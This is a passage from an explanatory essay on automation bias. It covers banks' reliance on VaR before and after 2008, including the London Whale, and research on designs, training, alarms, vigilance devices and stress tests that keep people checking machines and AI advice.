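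If a desk loses money on half of all days, a given ten-day run has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing only losses. Yet none of those losses has to exceed VaR, so a backtest would have recorded no breaches. The daily results gave the managers information that the VaR figure could not.

The story comes mainly from Goldman, which had a clear interest in telling it. The firm also took $10 billion of government capital in October 2008, and a later Senate investigation criticised it for selling mortgage securities to clients while betting against that market. But the meeting took place before most banks cut back, and it is a good example of verification because profit and loss on actual trades is at least partly independent of the risk model.

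### What the Turner Review criticised

The Turner Review by Britain's Financial Services Authority examined why so many banks' models went wrong together, and made three criticisms of how banks used VaR.

The first concerned short observation periods, often of 12 months. These encourage banks to take larger positions in calm years, and their buying helps keep markets calm. They also push banks to sell when markets become turbulent. A longer period does not solve the problem, as UBS used five years of data, which did not include a nationwide fall in house prices either.

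Estimates that combine short periods of data with a bell curve can greatly understate extreme losses. Some banks also claimed a precision that no data could support. Jorion cites Deutsche Bank, which reported that at the end of 2007 it needed capital of €13,611 million to survive a year with 99.98% confidence, meaning that it expected larger losses in only one year in 5,000. Jorion thought the true figure was uncertain by several billion euros.

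The third criticism was that VaR models leave out the effect of banks' own trading on the market, the weakness Danielsson and colleagues later emphasised. The FSA concluded that danger to the whole system may be highest when measured risk is lowest, because low figures encourage borrowing, which makes a crash worse.

The review also shows that in 2007 four unnamed banks held capital against trading losses equal to only 0.1% to 1.1% of their trading assets. The bank with the lowest percentage had 57% of its assets in trading, and a 0.1% fall in the value of those trading assets would have used up the capital held against them. A reader of the bank's published accounts could have calculated this.

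### Did they believe the number?

Not all of this reliance on VaR was necessarily automation bias. The FSA thought the mathematics of VaR gave "false assurance" that managers could ignore rapid lending and balance-sheet growth.

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, had warned against relying on value-at-risk (VaR) since the 1990s. In an interview at the time, he compared VaR to a faulty altimeter, arguing that a pilot who has one may crash, while a pilot with no altimeter will look out of the window. For *The 2007-09 Financial Crisis*, Ashby (2010) interviewed 20 people, mostly senior risk professionals, and reported that some institutions relied too much on quantitative models and too little on judgement. But his interviewees also blamed greed, sales cultures and pressure from competitors.

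Other researchers doubt that many users were fooled. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears (2014) interviewed people who built and used the Gaussian copula, a formula for how likely debts are to default together, which banks used to value CDOs. They found few "model dopes", their term for people who believe a model uncritically. Many knew the formula's faults but used it because its wide use made it easy to agree on prices, and because it let traders record profits at once and collect bonuses on them. MacKenzie and Spears studied credit models rather than VaR, and people interviewed after a disaster may remember more doubts than they had. Nocera similarly describes traders who knew that VaR ignored rare losses and chose trades that risked such losses.

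The two accounts predict different behaviour. People who defer to a model would trust it when their own money is at stake and heed it when it shows high risk. People who use it for profit would protect themselves privately, prefer models that produce low risk estimates, and look for ways round high ones.

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) studied how mid-level managers who worked with mortgage securities bought and sold their own homes. On average, these managers neither sold before the crash nor avoided buying at the top, so they apparently did not expect it. This counts against the idea that they sold securities they knew were bad, but it doesn't show that a model had persuaded them. They may have shared the common belief that house prices would keep rising, and liked VaR because it fitted that belief.

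Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity fell, its losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the next quarter. The effect was stronger when the bank had more to gain from reporting a low figure. Trust in a model would not explain this pattern, though a sudden rise in market volatility could explain some of it by reducing equity and pushing losses above VaR at the same time.

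According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, managers of UBS's fixed-income business wrote in May 2007 that their growth plans would need a substantial increase in VaR limits. This suggests that they did not defer much to the limits, since they expected to raise them as the business grew.

Still, the same regulator found no evidence that UBS's risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. The bank was adding to its super-senior holdings as late as the second quarter of 2007, which suggests that it did not expect a collapse. Most likely, people at different levels relied on VaR for different reasons. Traders knew what it left out and had reasons not to dwell on the omissions. Directors, who saw a net figure several steps removed from the positions, were more likely to assume that it captured the full risk.

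Pay could influence people even if none of them were cynical. UBS lent money to its own trading desks cheaply, and super-senior slices yielded slightly more than the desks paid to borrow. If the margin was 0.2 percentage points, $50 billion of these slices would earn $100 million a year. UBS lost about $21.7 billion on them, equal to 217 years of that income. A trader whose bonus depended on the current year's profit had little reason to question the AAA rating. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* notes that the bank blamed VaR, the rating agencies and pay that rewarded short-term profit.

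### Leverage, funding and ratings

Better use of VaR would not have prevented the crisis. A bank whose assets are 30 times its equity becomes insolvent if those assets fall by about 3.3%, whatever its risk reports contain. At 15 times, it can survive a fall of 6.6%. VaR contributed to the high borrowing because low VaR figures reduced the capital that banks needed for trading, but many banks had other reasons to borrow, such as low interest rates.

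Banks also used loans that they had to renew every few weeks, or even overnight, to finance assets that would take years to repay. The FSA reports that the amount of outstanding repurchase agreements, a common form of such borrowing, tripled between 2001 and 2007. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, ran out of money in September 2007 because it could no longer borrow in the markets, a problem almost unrelated to its trading VaR.

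AIG, the American insurer, had a more ambitious model that extended the VaR approach to the whole company. According to Jorion, AIG maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion more capital than it needed. It had also sold vast amounts of insurance against defaults, and later needed a government rescue of about $170 billion. Reliance on the model probably contributed to the failure, but the immediate pressure came from contracts that required AIG to hand over more collateral when its credit rating fell.

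Credit ratings may have done more damage than VaR. Investors relied on them to choose securities, and banks used them as an assumption in their VaR models. If UBS had corrected its formula but kept the AAA label, most of the $50 billion would still have looked safe. A rating is the opinion of an agency that the issuer pays, so trusting one partly means deferring to people rather than to a machine.

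### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's trading in 2012, four years after the crisis, showed unusually clearly how people react when VaR restricts them. The bank, whose predecessor had made VaR popular, lost at least $6.2 billion that year on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, traded these contracts in London in such quantities that other traders called the man responsible the London Whale. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013), reconstructs the events.

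In January 2012 the office's VaR exceeded its limit and pushed the whole bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. Senior managers temporarily raised the limits. Staff in the office had developed a new VaR model, and they pressed the bank's reviewers to approve it quickly. When it took effect at the end of the month, the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its holdings had not changed. This ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. Their net position grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

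The new model ran on spreadsheets into which an employee copied data by hand. JPMorgan's own inquiry (2013) later found an error in one of the formulas. To measure how much a price had changed, the spreadsheet was supposed to divide the difference between two values by their average, but it divided by their sum. Suppose a value rises from 100 to 110:

correct change = 10 ÷ 105 ≈ 9.5%

calculated change = 10 ÷ 210 ≈ 4.8%.

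The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so dividing by the sum instead of the average halved each affected change and made the market look less volatile than it was. Nobody had to falsify a figure for this to happen. A result that halves overnight deserves suspicion, but people who had hoped for a lower VaR had little reason to look for a fault in it.

On 13 April the bank reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67m. It did not mention that the model had changed, so investors had no way to know that the old model gave a higher figure. On 10 May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the average to $129m.

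The office also had warnings besides VaR. Between January and April it breached its various risk limits more than 330 times, and managers usually responded by raising the limit, disputing the measure or letting the breach continue. In February another of the bank's models estimated possible losses over a year at $6.3 billion. The office's chief market risk officer wrote that the results looked like "garbage". The staff had two models to choose from and accepted the one that allowed them to carry on. The $6.3 billion estimate matched the final loss partly by luck, since the model estimated a bad outcome and not the most likely one.

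## Designing machines so that people check them

Managers at JPMorgan explained away hundreds of warnings, and a better screen would probably not have stopped them. But many of the pilots, doctors and students in the experiments made mistakes because checking took effort and nothing in the machine's output suggested that it was worthwhile. Designers can make checking easier and have the machine indicate when its output is worth checking.

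### Information instead of instructions

An aid can display information and leave the decision to the person. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how much difference this makes. Thirty airline pilots each used one of three versions of a planning program to reroute flights around bad weather. In every version, pilots could sketch a route on a map while the computer worked out details such as fuel use. One version could also search for a route within limits the pilot set, and another suggested a route without being asked.

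In one scenario the suggested route was poor because the program treated the weather forecast as certain. Engineers call such a program *brittle*, meaning that it works well only in situations its designers anticipated. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. In a 1997 paper on both groups, the team reported that an early, bad suggestion led to a 30% increase in people choosing a poor plan, compared with people whose program made no suggestions. Without suggestions, however, people have to do more of the planning themselves and may overlook a good route that the computer would have found.

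Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar pattern in a simulated battle, where people had to decide quickly which enemy unit to attack and with what. Participants chose correctly 89% of the time unaided and 70% of the time when the aid was wrong, a drop of 19 percentage points. The drop was largest when the aid named a single best choice. Correct advice could have raised accuracy by at most 11 points, so by the break-even formula used for the icing aid, this aid would have to be right at least 63% of the time (19 ÷ 30) to improve accuracy.

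In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder describe an icing experiment that compared a status display, which showed pilots where the ice was, with a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it. Wrong information did more harm on the command display. But each group had only nine pilots, and according to Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, a later experiment did not reproduce the difference.

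The failed replication is not very surprising. A pilot trained to handle ice on the tail hardly needs instructions after reading "ice on the tail", so the status display left little to work out. To leave the pilot a real judgement to make, an aid probably has to show only the temperature and airflow readings, but a pilot who is about to stall has no time to interpret them.

### Stating how sure the machine is

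A person who knows only that an aid is right 80% of the time can't tell in which cases it is wrong. If the aid displayed a confidence level for each case, the person could use it to decide when to check.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that diagnosed icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw a continually updated display of its current confidence and how that had changed. These pilots stalled significantly less often and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This may be the most useful result, because pilots can recover from a wrong diagnosis if they treat it as provisional.

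Tests with AI systems have been less encouraging. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) had people predict others' incomes with help from a model. Participants followed the model more when its stated confidence was higher, as the designers intended, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The model tended to have low confidence in cases that people also found hard, so they rarely had a better answer of their own. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* describes the wider research as mixed. In one experiment it cites, stating confidence as a percentage had little effect on reliance when people also knew the model's overall accuracy.

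Stated confidence is useful only if it is *calibrated*, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. If only 60 of 100 such answers are right, a user who skips the checks expects 10 errors and gets 40. Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) found that people over-relied on an overconfident AI system and under-relied on an underconfident one. When the researchers helped people notice the poor calibration, those people accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones.

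Chatbots convey confidence mostly through wording. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated how often language models were right when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates were closer to the truth when the wording was changed to match the model's internal estimate of its certainty. In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions with an AI search tool. They agreed with it less, and answered more accurately, when it began uncertain answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect.

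### Explanations that people can check

Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI system's bad advice, using tasks such as judging whether a review was favourable and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, explanations based on similar examples, and those that list the features behind a decision, had no effect on appropriate reliance.

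An explanation can make people more likely to accept a machine's answer without helping them judge it, because they may take the presence of one as a sign that the system is competent. Raees and Papangelis point out that an explanation can be wrong even when the answer is right. It can also misrepresent how the system reached its decision.

Some explanations do help people catch a machine's errors. In experiments by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), people had to find the exit from a maze, and an AI system suggested one. In difficult mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions if the system also highlighted its path. A path to the wrong exit has to cross a wall, so people could check the suggestion by tracing the path, which was much quicker than solving the maze. In easy mazes the highlighted path made little difference, since people could solve the maze about as quickly as they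 could check the path.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) argue that, as a general rule, explanations help people decide better only when they make an answer easier to verify. Checking by hand whether 8,051 is a prime number takes several minutes, but if a program shows that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm in seconds that it is not. But if a program predicts that a borrower will default, mainly because of low income and a short credit history, a loan officer can confirm both facts and still not know whether the borrower will default.

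Many questions that people ask chatbots have answers that are hard to check, as in the loan example, but links to sources can make some of them checkable. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that a chatbot's explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Designers can supply sources, though they cannot plan for contradictions. Sources take time to read and help only if the user opens them or at least notices that they do not fit the answer.

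### Making people think first

A *cognitive forcing function* interrupts a quick decision and makes the person think. The term comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry promoted such interruptions as a way to prevent diagnostic errors. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to reduce the carbohydrates. An AI system suggested a replacement, and the researchers tried three ways of holding it back:

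- People made their own choice, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked to ask for it.

Together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than they did when shown the suggestion and an explanation at once, though they still accepted many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

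People who make a judgement before seeing a machine's output can become reluctant to change it. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who recorded a provisional judgement before seeing the AI's output agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. They did not take longer, presumably because radiologists form a judgement anyway.

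More recent work has found similar results. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson (2025) tested three changes to a chatbot's answers on 400 people. One added a warning not to rely on the chatbot, another highlighted uncertain passages, and the third gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer. The changes reduced over-reliance, but people also rejected more good advice, so they generally got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that helped, but cite only one paper for it. Across all methods, they count seven positive results, five negative ones and six with no clear effect.

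In 20 of the 22 papers in their review, people made their own decision before seeing the advice, because researchers need a first answer to measure how much the advice changes it. If deciding first reduces over-reliance, most of these experiments understate how much people over-rely on everyday tools that show their answer immediately.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many errors it prevents and how serious they are. Suppose advice is wrong in 5% of cases, and a 30-second wait cuts the share of wrong advice that people accept from 50% to 40%. The wait then prevents one error in every 200 cases (0.05 × 0.10), or one for every 100 minutes of waiting. That much waiting is justified to prevent a missed tumour, but not a misplaced comma. Staff who dislike the wait may also find a way round it, which short experiments with paid volunteers would not reveal.

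### Handing the task back

The designs so far deal with advice, so they do little for someone who has stopped watching a machine that runs by itself and gives no advice to hold back or explain. *Adaptive automation* shifts the task between the person and the machine while the work is under way. It can return the task to the person at set times, when their performance drops, or when their attention seems to lapse.

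Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this with the gauge, steering and fuel tasks of the 1993 experiment. People worked for three half-hour sessions while a machine watched the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had missed too many of the machine's failures took over, and the control groups never did. Every group detected few of the machine's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the takeover, the first two groups detected significantly more than before.

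The manual period took only 10 of the 90 minutes. During it, people also saw faults appear and disappear as they watched the gauges themselves, which may have corrected the impression that little happened there. But only 40 minutes of automated work followed, so the experiment can't show how often a pilot on a long flight would need another manual period.

More frequent switching did no obvious harm in a small 1992 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues had people do three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then automated one task for ten minutes, then returned it, and repeated this cycle four times. Automating one task at first improved performance on some of the others, but the benefit shrank with practice. People did not get significantly worse at a task when they took it back. However, they later reported only half of the small deviations in steering and a quarter of those in fuel management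 that occurred while the task was automated. Each group had only six people, so moderate harm could have gone undetected.

Switching when attention drops is harder, because the machine has to detect the drop. Cameras in cars use the direction of the driver's gaze. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, used electrical activity recorded from the scalp. They calculated an engagement index from the strength of three frequency bands,

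engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta),

and updated it every two seconds. When the index changed enough, the steering task switched between manual and automatic. For comparison, each person in a second group received the same pattern of switches as someone in the first, unconnected to their own brain activity. Any advantage for the first group would therefore come from the timing of the switches and not from switching as such.

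With 40 students, the timing of the switching made no significant difference to performance on any task, including detecting the machine's failures. But students whom a questionnaire had identified as prone to complacency had better situation awareness when their own brain activity controlled the switching. Leaving the choice to a busy operator can make performance worse. In a further experiment, people who pressed a button to turn on automatic steering for ten seconds at a time managed their fuel worse and reported a higher workload than people who received the same switches without asking for them.

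*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites a study by Bailey and others among those showing that adaptive automation improves performance, workload, situation awareness and skill. If this is the same study, it supports only the claim about situation awareness, and only for some people. There is better evidence for returning a task to the operator for a fixed period than for inferring the operator's mental state.

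### Alarms that people still answer

An alarm saves people from having to monitor a system constantly, but someone has to choose the reading at which it sounds. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also causes more false alarms. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) found that most people respond to alarms about as often as they expect them to be true, a habit called *probability matching*. If a quarter of alarms are true, they respond to about a quarter of all alarms.

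Suppose a sensor checks a pump once an hour for 10,000 hours, and the pump is faulty in 20 of those hours. Readings from a healthy pump follow a bell curve, and readings from a faulty pump follow the same curve shifted upwards by 3.5 standard deviations. The table compares two thresholds for this sensor.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that set off the alarm | 19 of 20 (95%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
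| False alarms | About 320 (3.2% of healthy hours) | About 24 (0.24%) |
| Share of alarms that are true | 19 ÷ 339 = 5.6% | 15 ÷ 39 = 38% |
| Faults dealt with if people answer every alarm | 19 | 15 |
| Faults dealt with if people match probabilities | 19 × 0.056 ≈ 1 | 15 × 0.38 ≈ 6 |

An engineer who counts only missed faults would choose the low threshold, but that could be a much worse choice with real operators. Six out of 20 is still poor. A sensor that separates faulty from healthy pumps more clearly would allow both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

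Laboratory findings of probability matching may overstate the problem in real settings, where people can often look at other evidence before deciding whether to respond. Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 collision warnings given to US air traffic controllers, of which almost half were false. They found little sign that controllers at centres with more false warnings were slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them. The controllers had radar and had often seen the conflict already, whereas a nurse who hears an alarm from another room has only the sound to go on.

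When an alarm sometimes misses events, people stop trusting its silence and watch the raw data themselves, which takes attention away from other work. Researchers disagree about whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) found that false alarms hurt performance on the monitored task more than misses did, while Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found a weak trend in the other direction among controllers. Which is worse probably depends on how easily people can see the raw data.

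A *likelihood alarm* has more than one level, such as amber for a possible fault and red for a probable one. With the pump's two thresholds, 38% of red alarms would be true. The roughly 300 amber alarms would include the other four detectable faults, so a little over 1% of them would be true. Operators could answer red alarms at once and check amber ones when they had time. But if they matched probabilities, responding to each level about as often as its alarms were true, they would ignore nearly all the amber alarms, and the second level would add almost nothing. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic warnings, calls for more research on the benefits of likelihood alarms.

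### How the designs compare

Few experiments have tested these designs against one another. The evidence on AI advice also comes mostly from people with no training in the task and little at stake. Among the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 of 22 used laypeople, and seven used simulated AI systems. The ratings in the last column are therefore judgements about the direction of each effect, and the size could differ a lot in a hospital or a cockpit.

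| Design | Error it reduces | Cost in time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information instead of instructions | Following wrong advice | The person has to work out what to do | Moderate: professionals took part in several experiments, but one finding did not replicate |
| Confidence stated for each case | Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice | A glance | Good in one flight simulator, mixed for AI systems; poor calibration does harm |
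| Explanations | Following wrong advice, if checking is quicker than solving the task | Reading and checking | Good that many explanations fail; moderate that checkable ones help |
| Own judgement before advice | Following wrong advice, though people may reject more right advice | From nothing to doing the whole task unaided | Moderate for less over-reliance, weak for better decisions |
| Returning the task at intervals | Missing the machine's failures | Ten minutes in 90 in the main test | Limited: one clear laboratory result |
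| Returning the task when attention drops | Missing the machine's failures | Depends on how often it switches | Weak: no significant gain in detection |
| Higher alarm thresholds | Ignoring true alarms | Saves time, but more faults pass without an alarm | Good in the laboratory, weaker in real work |

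## Training, work practices and rules that keep people engaged

An employer who cannot redesign a machine can still train its users, change how they work, or check on them. The obvious ways of doing this worked poorly in experiments. Indramani Singh and colleagues (2001) gave people up to an hour of extra manual practice at the flight-simulation tasks, but it did not reduce their complacency with the automatic gauge monitor. This would make sense if the problem is attention, because people in 1993 already knew how to read the gauges and caught about 97% of the faults the monitor missed when they had nothing else to do.

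Warnings worked slightly better. Skitka and colleagues (2000) briefed some students on automation bias and the errors it causes. These students followed fewer of the aid's wrong instructions, but they did not catch more of the events it failed to announce. This may be because a wrong instruction reminds people of the briefing, and they get no such reminder when the aid misses an event. Mosier and colleagues (2001) then gave professional airline crews similar training, and added a prompt to some crews' displays to verify what the automation reported. Neither the training nor the prompt had a measurable effect.

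The airline crews, like Skitka's pairs of students, did no better than people who had worked alone. Some crews even shared the false memory of other signs of an engine fire. If two people each missed 40% of an aid's failures, and their misses were independent, both would miss only 16%. A pair that does no better than one person must be missing mostly the same failures, perhaps because both rely on the aid or each assumes the other is watching.

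A second check isn't worth much unless it is independent. Many European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, often without seeing each other's opinion. This protects against one reader's lapse, but less so if both readers see marks from the same software.

### Meeting failures in training

People check a machine more thoroughly if they have seen it fail in training than if they have only been told it can. In the life-support simulation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students. Half saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might be wrong. The first group later opened more of the readings needed to check a diagnosis, though still not all of them. The experiment was too small to show whether the extra checking also kept people from accepting wrong diagnoses.

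In a companion experiment, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) compared aids that gave wrong diagnoses with aids that failed to raise the alarm. Trainees became more careful only about the kind of failure they had met. Trainers therefore have to guess which failures will occur. The Air France copilot had practised for unreliable airspeed four months before the crash, but not at high altitude.

People can also practise dividing their attention. In *variable-priority training*, they do several tasks at once while an instructor keeps changing which one matters most, so that they learn to shift their attention deliberately. Ulla Metzger and colleagues (2000) tried this with the flight-simulation tasks, and Parasuraman and Manzey list it in their review among the measures that helped somewhat. It fits the attention account better than extra practice does, because it trains the skill people seem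 to lack when they stop checking the gauges.

### Answering for the result

Accountability had a clearer effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested 181 students in 2000 and found that those held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Students held accountable for their speed did not improve.

Accountability may simply have made the students try harder. That would still be useful in a single session, when they had nothing to lose by concentrating, but people can't keep up extra effort through a ten-hour night shift. The result for speed counts partly against this objection, because a general increase in effort should also have helped the students who were accountable for speed. But they may have tried just as hard and put the effort into reacting quickly.

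Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and found that accountability improves judgement only under certain conditions. People think more carefully if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know and who cares how they decided. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. Many workplaces don't meet these conditions. At JPMorgan, for example, the staff who reviewed the new VaR model knew which result their colleagues wanted.

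What managers measure also matters. A radiology department that counts scans per hour makes its doctors accountable for speed, and accountability for speed did not help the students.

### Devices that test whether anyone is attending

Railways have long used machines to check that the driver is able to act. The simplest is the *dead man's pedal*, which stops the train if the driver's foot comes off it. In January 2003 a train derailed at Waterfall, near Sydney, killing seven people. The inquiry concluded that the driver had probably had a heart attack and that his weight had kept the pedal down. Pedals are also easy to bypass. After a collision near Hinton, Alberta, killed 23 people in 1986, an inquiry heard that freight crews often put a heavy object on the pedal.

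A *vigilance device* requires the operator to act repeatedly. On German trains, the driver must release a pedal at least every 30 seconds. Otherwise a light comes on, a buzzer sounds about 2.5 seconds later, and the brakes come on about 2.5 seconds after that. At 160 km/h, the train covers about 1.6 km in those 35 seconds. The device stops the train if the driver collapses, but a bored driver can release the pedal by habit while thinking about something else.

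Ships use a slower version, the bridge navigational watch alarm. Under the standard of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, the officer on watch must press a button or move a control at an interval the master sets between 3 and 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes, and an alarm sounds on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds for the master or another officer.

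The container ship *NCL Salten* had a bridge alarm of this kind. On 22 May 2025 the ship failed to turn in a Norwegian fjord and ran onto the lawn of a house at about 16 knots. The second officer admitted falling asleep and said no alarm had sounded. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that inspectors found the alarm switched off. Baird Maritime's *Norwegian probe reveals containership's bridge alarms had been switched off* notes that this supports his account. A spokesperson for the Norwegian Maritime Authority said the accident might not have happened if the alarm had been on.

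This finding comes from inspectors who examined the ship after the grounding, and their inspection does not establish who switched the alarm off or why. Norway's accident investigators had not added a report on the ship to NSIA's *Published reports* by July 2026. The IMO standard restricts the controls for switching the alarm off to the master, so the officer on watch, whom police charged, may not have been the only person at fault.

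A watch alarm can be switched on and still sound too late if its interval is too long. At 16 knots a ship covers 0.8 nautical miles in three minutes and 3.2 in twelve, a long way in a fjord. The captain of the *Eileen Rita*, a fishing vessel that hit an island near Boston in April 2025, had adjusted the autopilot just before sitting down and thought he had fallen asleep about ten minutes before the impact. Baird Maritime's *Captain’s exhaustion ends in fishing vessel grounding* reports the NTSB's view that a watch alarm might have woken him if the boat had carried one set to a suitable interval. A three-minute alarm would probably have sounded in time, but a twelve-minute alarm would not.

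The captain had slept for eight hours in the previous 48, and an alarm cannot make up for lost sleep. A watch alarm also cannot detect an officer who is awake but mistaken, as the officers on the Royal Majesty were.

Airports test screeners as they work, using *threat image projection* software that inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. The software then shows the screener whether they caught or missed the fake threat. This gives screeners frequent feedback on a task that would otherwise give them almost none, and gives their employer a record of how many threats each one finds.

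The fakes also make threats less rare. Suppose one bag in a million contains a bomb, and the software adds a fake threat to one bag in 100. For a screener who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, the evidence needed to stop a bag falls from odds of about a million to one to about 99 to one, so fainter signs become worth acting on. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found support for this in the laboratory, where short bursts of searching with common targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets in the period that followed.

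Inserting fake images of threats into bag X-rays is the most direct remedy for complacency at work, because a screener can't satisfy it just by pressing a button. But screeners may learn to recognise the stock of fake images, which won't include a new kind of bomb. In 2015 undercover testers reportedly got banned items past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although those checkpoints already used fake images. At least one tester carried the item on his body, where a bag X-ray would not show it.

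An office could plant known errors in an AI assistant's outputs in the same way. Because a planted error left in a contract or a prescription does real harm, the office would need a reliable way to remove any that nobody caught, as airport software does when it reveals the fake.

### Flying by hand on purpose

Aviation regulators have tried to restore pilots' practice in manual flying as well as their attention. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed, after its analysis of flight data found an increase in handling errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice a few months later. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB recommended that the airline allow more manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. The FAA returned to the subject in 2017 and again in 2022, with broader guidance on managing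 the flight path.

None of this shows that pilots now fly better. In January 2016 the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation found that the FAA was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether airlines followed the 2013 advice, let alone whether it worked.

Better evidence supports the idea behind the advice. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly chosen airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. Pilots were not assigned to fleets at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed, but choosing participants at random within the airline kept keen volunteers from distorting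 the result.

A long-haul pilot who makes two landings a month and flies the last five minutes of each by hand gets only two hours of practice a year. This practice also does little to maintain navigation skills, which were much worse than hand-flying skills among Casner's pilots.

Pilots also cannot practise everything on ordinary flights. Rules in most of the world require aircraft cruising between 29,000 and 41,000 feet to hold their altitude automatically, because as little as 1,000 feet may separate them vertically. Air France 447 was in that band when its autopilot disconnected. Pilots can practise for such a failure safely only in a simulator, and since March 2019 US rules have required airline pilots to practise flying by hand with unreliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall. This training matches a known accident more closely than any other measure taken in aviation, but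 that is also a weakness if trainees become careful only about failures they have already met.

### Stress tests and challenges to a bank's models

Bank managers can use a *stress test* to estimate, without relying on the VaR model, what a bank would lose if a particular event occurred, however low the probability the model assigns to it. The bank chooses a scenario, such as a 30% fall in house prices, works out what each asset would then be worth, and adds up the losses.

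If UBS's $50 billion of super-senior slices each covered the top 60% of a pool, a 60% fall in the pools would have cost the bank about $17 billion. Anyone could have worked this out in 2006 with simple arithmetic and no price history, which VaR and expected shortfall both usually need. In a *reverse stress test*, staff start from the bank's failure and work out what could cause it, so they can't avoid that result by choosing a mild scenario.

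Banks ran stress tests before 2008, but much of the trouble was that the scenarios were too mild. Andrew Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, recalled a banker explaining at a meeting that staff had no incentive to show managers a severe test. In a shock that bad, the banker said, they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the state would have to rescue the bank anyway.

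Regulators therefore began to set the scenarios themselves. In 2009 US authorities tested the 19 largest bank groups and told ten to raise about $75 billion in total. But a regulator can also choose the wrong scenario. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European test of July 2011 comfortably and needed a rescue that October. A manager who treats a passed stress test as proof of safety is relying on it much as others relied on VaR.

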